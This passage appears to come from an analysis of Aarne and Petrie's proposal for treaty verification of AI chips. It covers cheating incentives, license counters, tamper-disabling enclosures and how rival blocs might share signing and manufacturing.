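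These results depend heavily on W. When W is 2, cheating is worthwhile whenever Q is above 56%. In the model, losing to a rival is also no better than a nuclear war, which Aarne and Petrie admit is unrealistic.

Certificates also can't account for chips that a state falsely reports as lost. Aarne and Petrie suggest withholding operating licenses from missing chips, but that would require the off-switch that this design leaves out.

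Petrie and Aarne reply that verification only has to make cheating costly, and they cite the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention is a poor example because the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons program while a party to it. Verification of AI chips would have to work much better than the convention did.

### Treaty enforcement

If a verification agreement collapses, every chip can immediately be used for work the agreement banned. States that fear this might want the full three-layer chip, with the counter spread over many embedded blocks and an enclosure that disables the chip when someone opens it. Petrie and Aarne expect that a state openly breaking a treaty could assign thousands of experts to find flaws. A single flaw in the policy engine might free all of that state's chips at once. With a separate license counter, those chips would still stop within six days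 if each had one rule A license and the other states refused to sign more.

Even with a perfect counter, someone must decide who signs the licenses. The options are the same as in the truth table, with signers in place of layers. If two rival blocs must both sign, either can switch off the other's chips by refusing to sign, but if one signature is enough, a bloc that breaks the treaty can license its own chips.

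The blocs also have to agree on who builds the chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could make the enclosures for the other's chips, since it would want those enclosures to be hard to open. They reject this arrangement for guarantee processors, because the maker could hide a flaw in the license mechanism and use it to restrict its rival's chips.
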